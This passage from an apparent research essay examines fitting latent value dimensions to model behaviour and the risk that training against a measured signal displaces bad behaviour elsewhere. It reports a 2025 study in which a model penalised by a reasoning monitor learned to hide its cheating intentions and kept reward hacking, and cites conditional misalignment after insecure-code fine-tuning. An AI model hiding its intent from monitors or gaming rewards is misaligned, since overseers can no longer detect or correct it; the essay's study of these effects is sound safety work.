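A thousand latents would be much harder to fit than ten. A similarity table for ten features has 55 distinct entries, while one for a thousand has 500,500. Fine-tuning a model in one direction and measuring all thousand latents gives at most about a thousand numbers, so filling in the table would take at least several hundred training runs unless the table had a simpler pattern. The latents could also be rotated without changing the fit, so two laboratories could find the same structure and give its dimensions different names.

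The proposal raises a more serious worry that correcting the thousand measured dimensions could push bad behaviour into a thousand others. The maze model shows how this might happen. Suppose an agent trains on red crosses, and a penalty keeps it from valuing red more than other colours. Training still raises the goal's value to 1.43, so the preference for crosses has to grow to make up the difference. Someone who measured only the preference for red would think the penalty had worked, although the agent pursues red crosses as much as ever.

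This happens because training still rewards reaching the red cross. If nothing rewards the unwanted behaviour, suppressing it in one place creates no pressure for it to appear in another. That pressure remains in reward hacking, where a model earns reward by cheating on its task. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor caught signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

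The results on conditional misalignment are milder. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared on standard questions. With the coding cue, they fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate on standard questions but far below the rates for the mixed datasets. The harmless training seems to have weakened the bad behaviour everywhere, though less in the context it didn't cover. This looks more like incomplete removal than a shift of the behaviour to another context.

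The proposal recommends gentle measurement, which means not training directly on the signals developers use to see what a model is doing. If developers must train on such a signal, targeting a broad statistic may be safer than forcing the model to give identical answers. For example, training a model to ignore one cue for sycophancy can accidentally make its written reasoning less faithful, and training on broader statistics does better.

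### Is it enough for latents to predict?

One reply to most of these problems is that latents need only predict behaviour. An Elo rating, for example, can predict chess results even if nothing in the player's head corresponds to it. This reply completely answers the concern about rotation, and it also deals with the split between colour and shape. Latents can even forecast the behaviour of the agent that wants to avoid crosses but plans backwards, as long as its planning stays the same. If further training corrected its planning, the agent would start to avoid crosses and the forecast would be wrong.

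The reply fails for the lever, because the two agents behave identically only until the lever changes, and the main purpose of these summaries is to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment, given its past behaviour and the assumption that it acts on an internal model of the world. The paper describes these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. If a summary gives one confident prediction where the bounds allow several, the extra confidence must come from an assumption, such as that values add up across features.

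A summary can also predict an agent's behaviour without providing a way to change it. A thermometer reading predicts whether a room feels cold, but warming the thermometer doesn't heat the room. Editing the cheese channels gave partial control over the agent's movement, but most of the edits to GPT-OSS-20B had no effect.

A latent can also lose its predictive power when developers use it as a training target. In the example with the penalty on red, the preference for red would have predicted well how strongly the agent pursued red crosses, until the penalty removed the connection. Developers could check for this by keeping a second set of behavioural tests out of training and seeing whether the latent still predicts their results.
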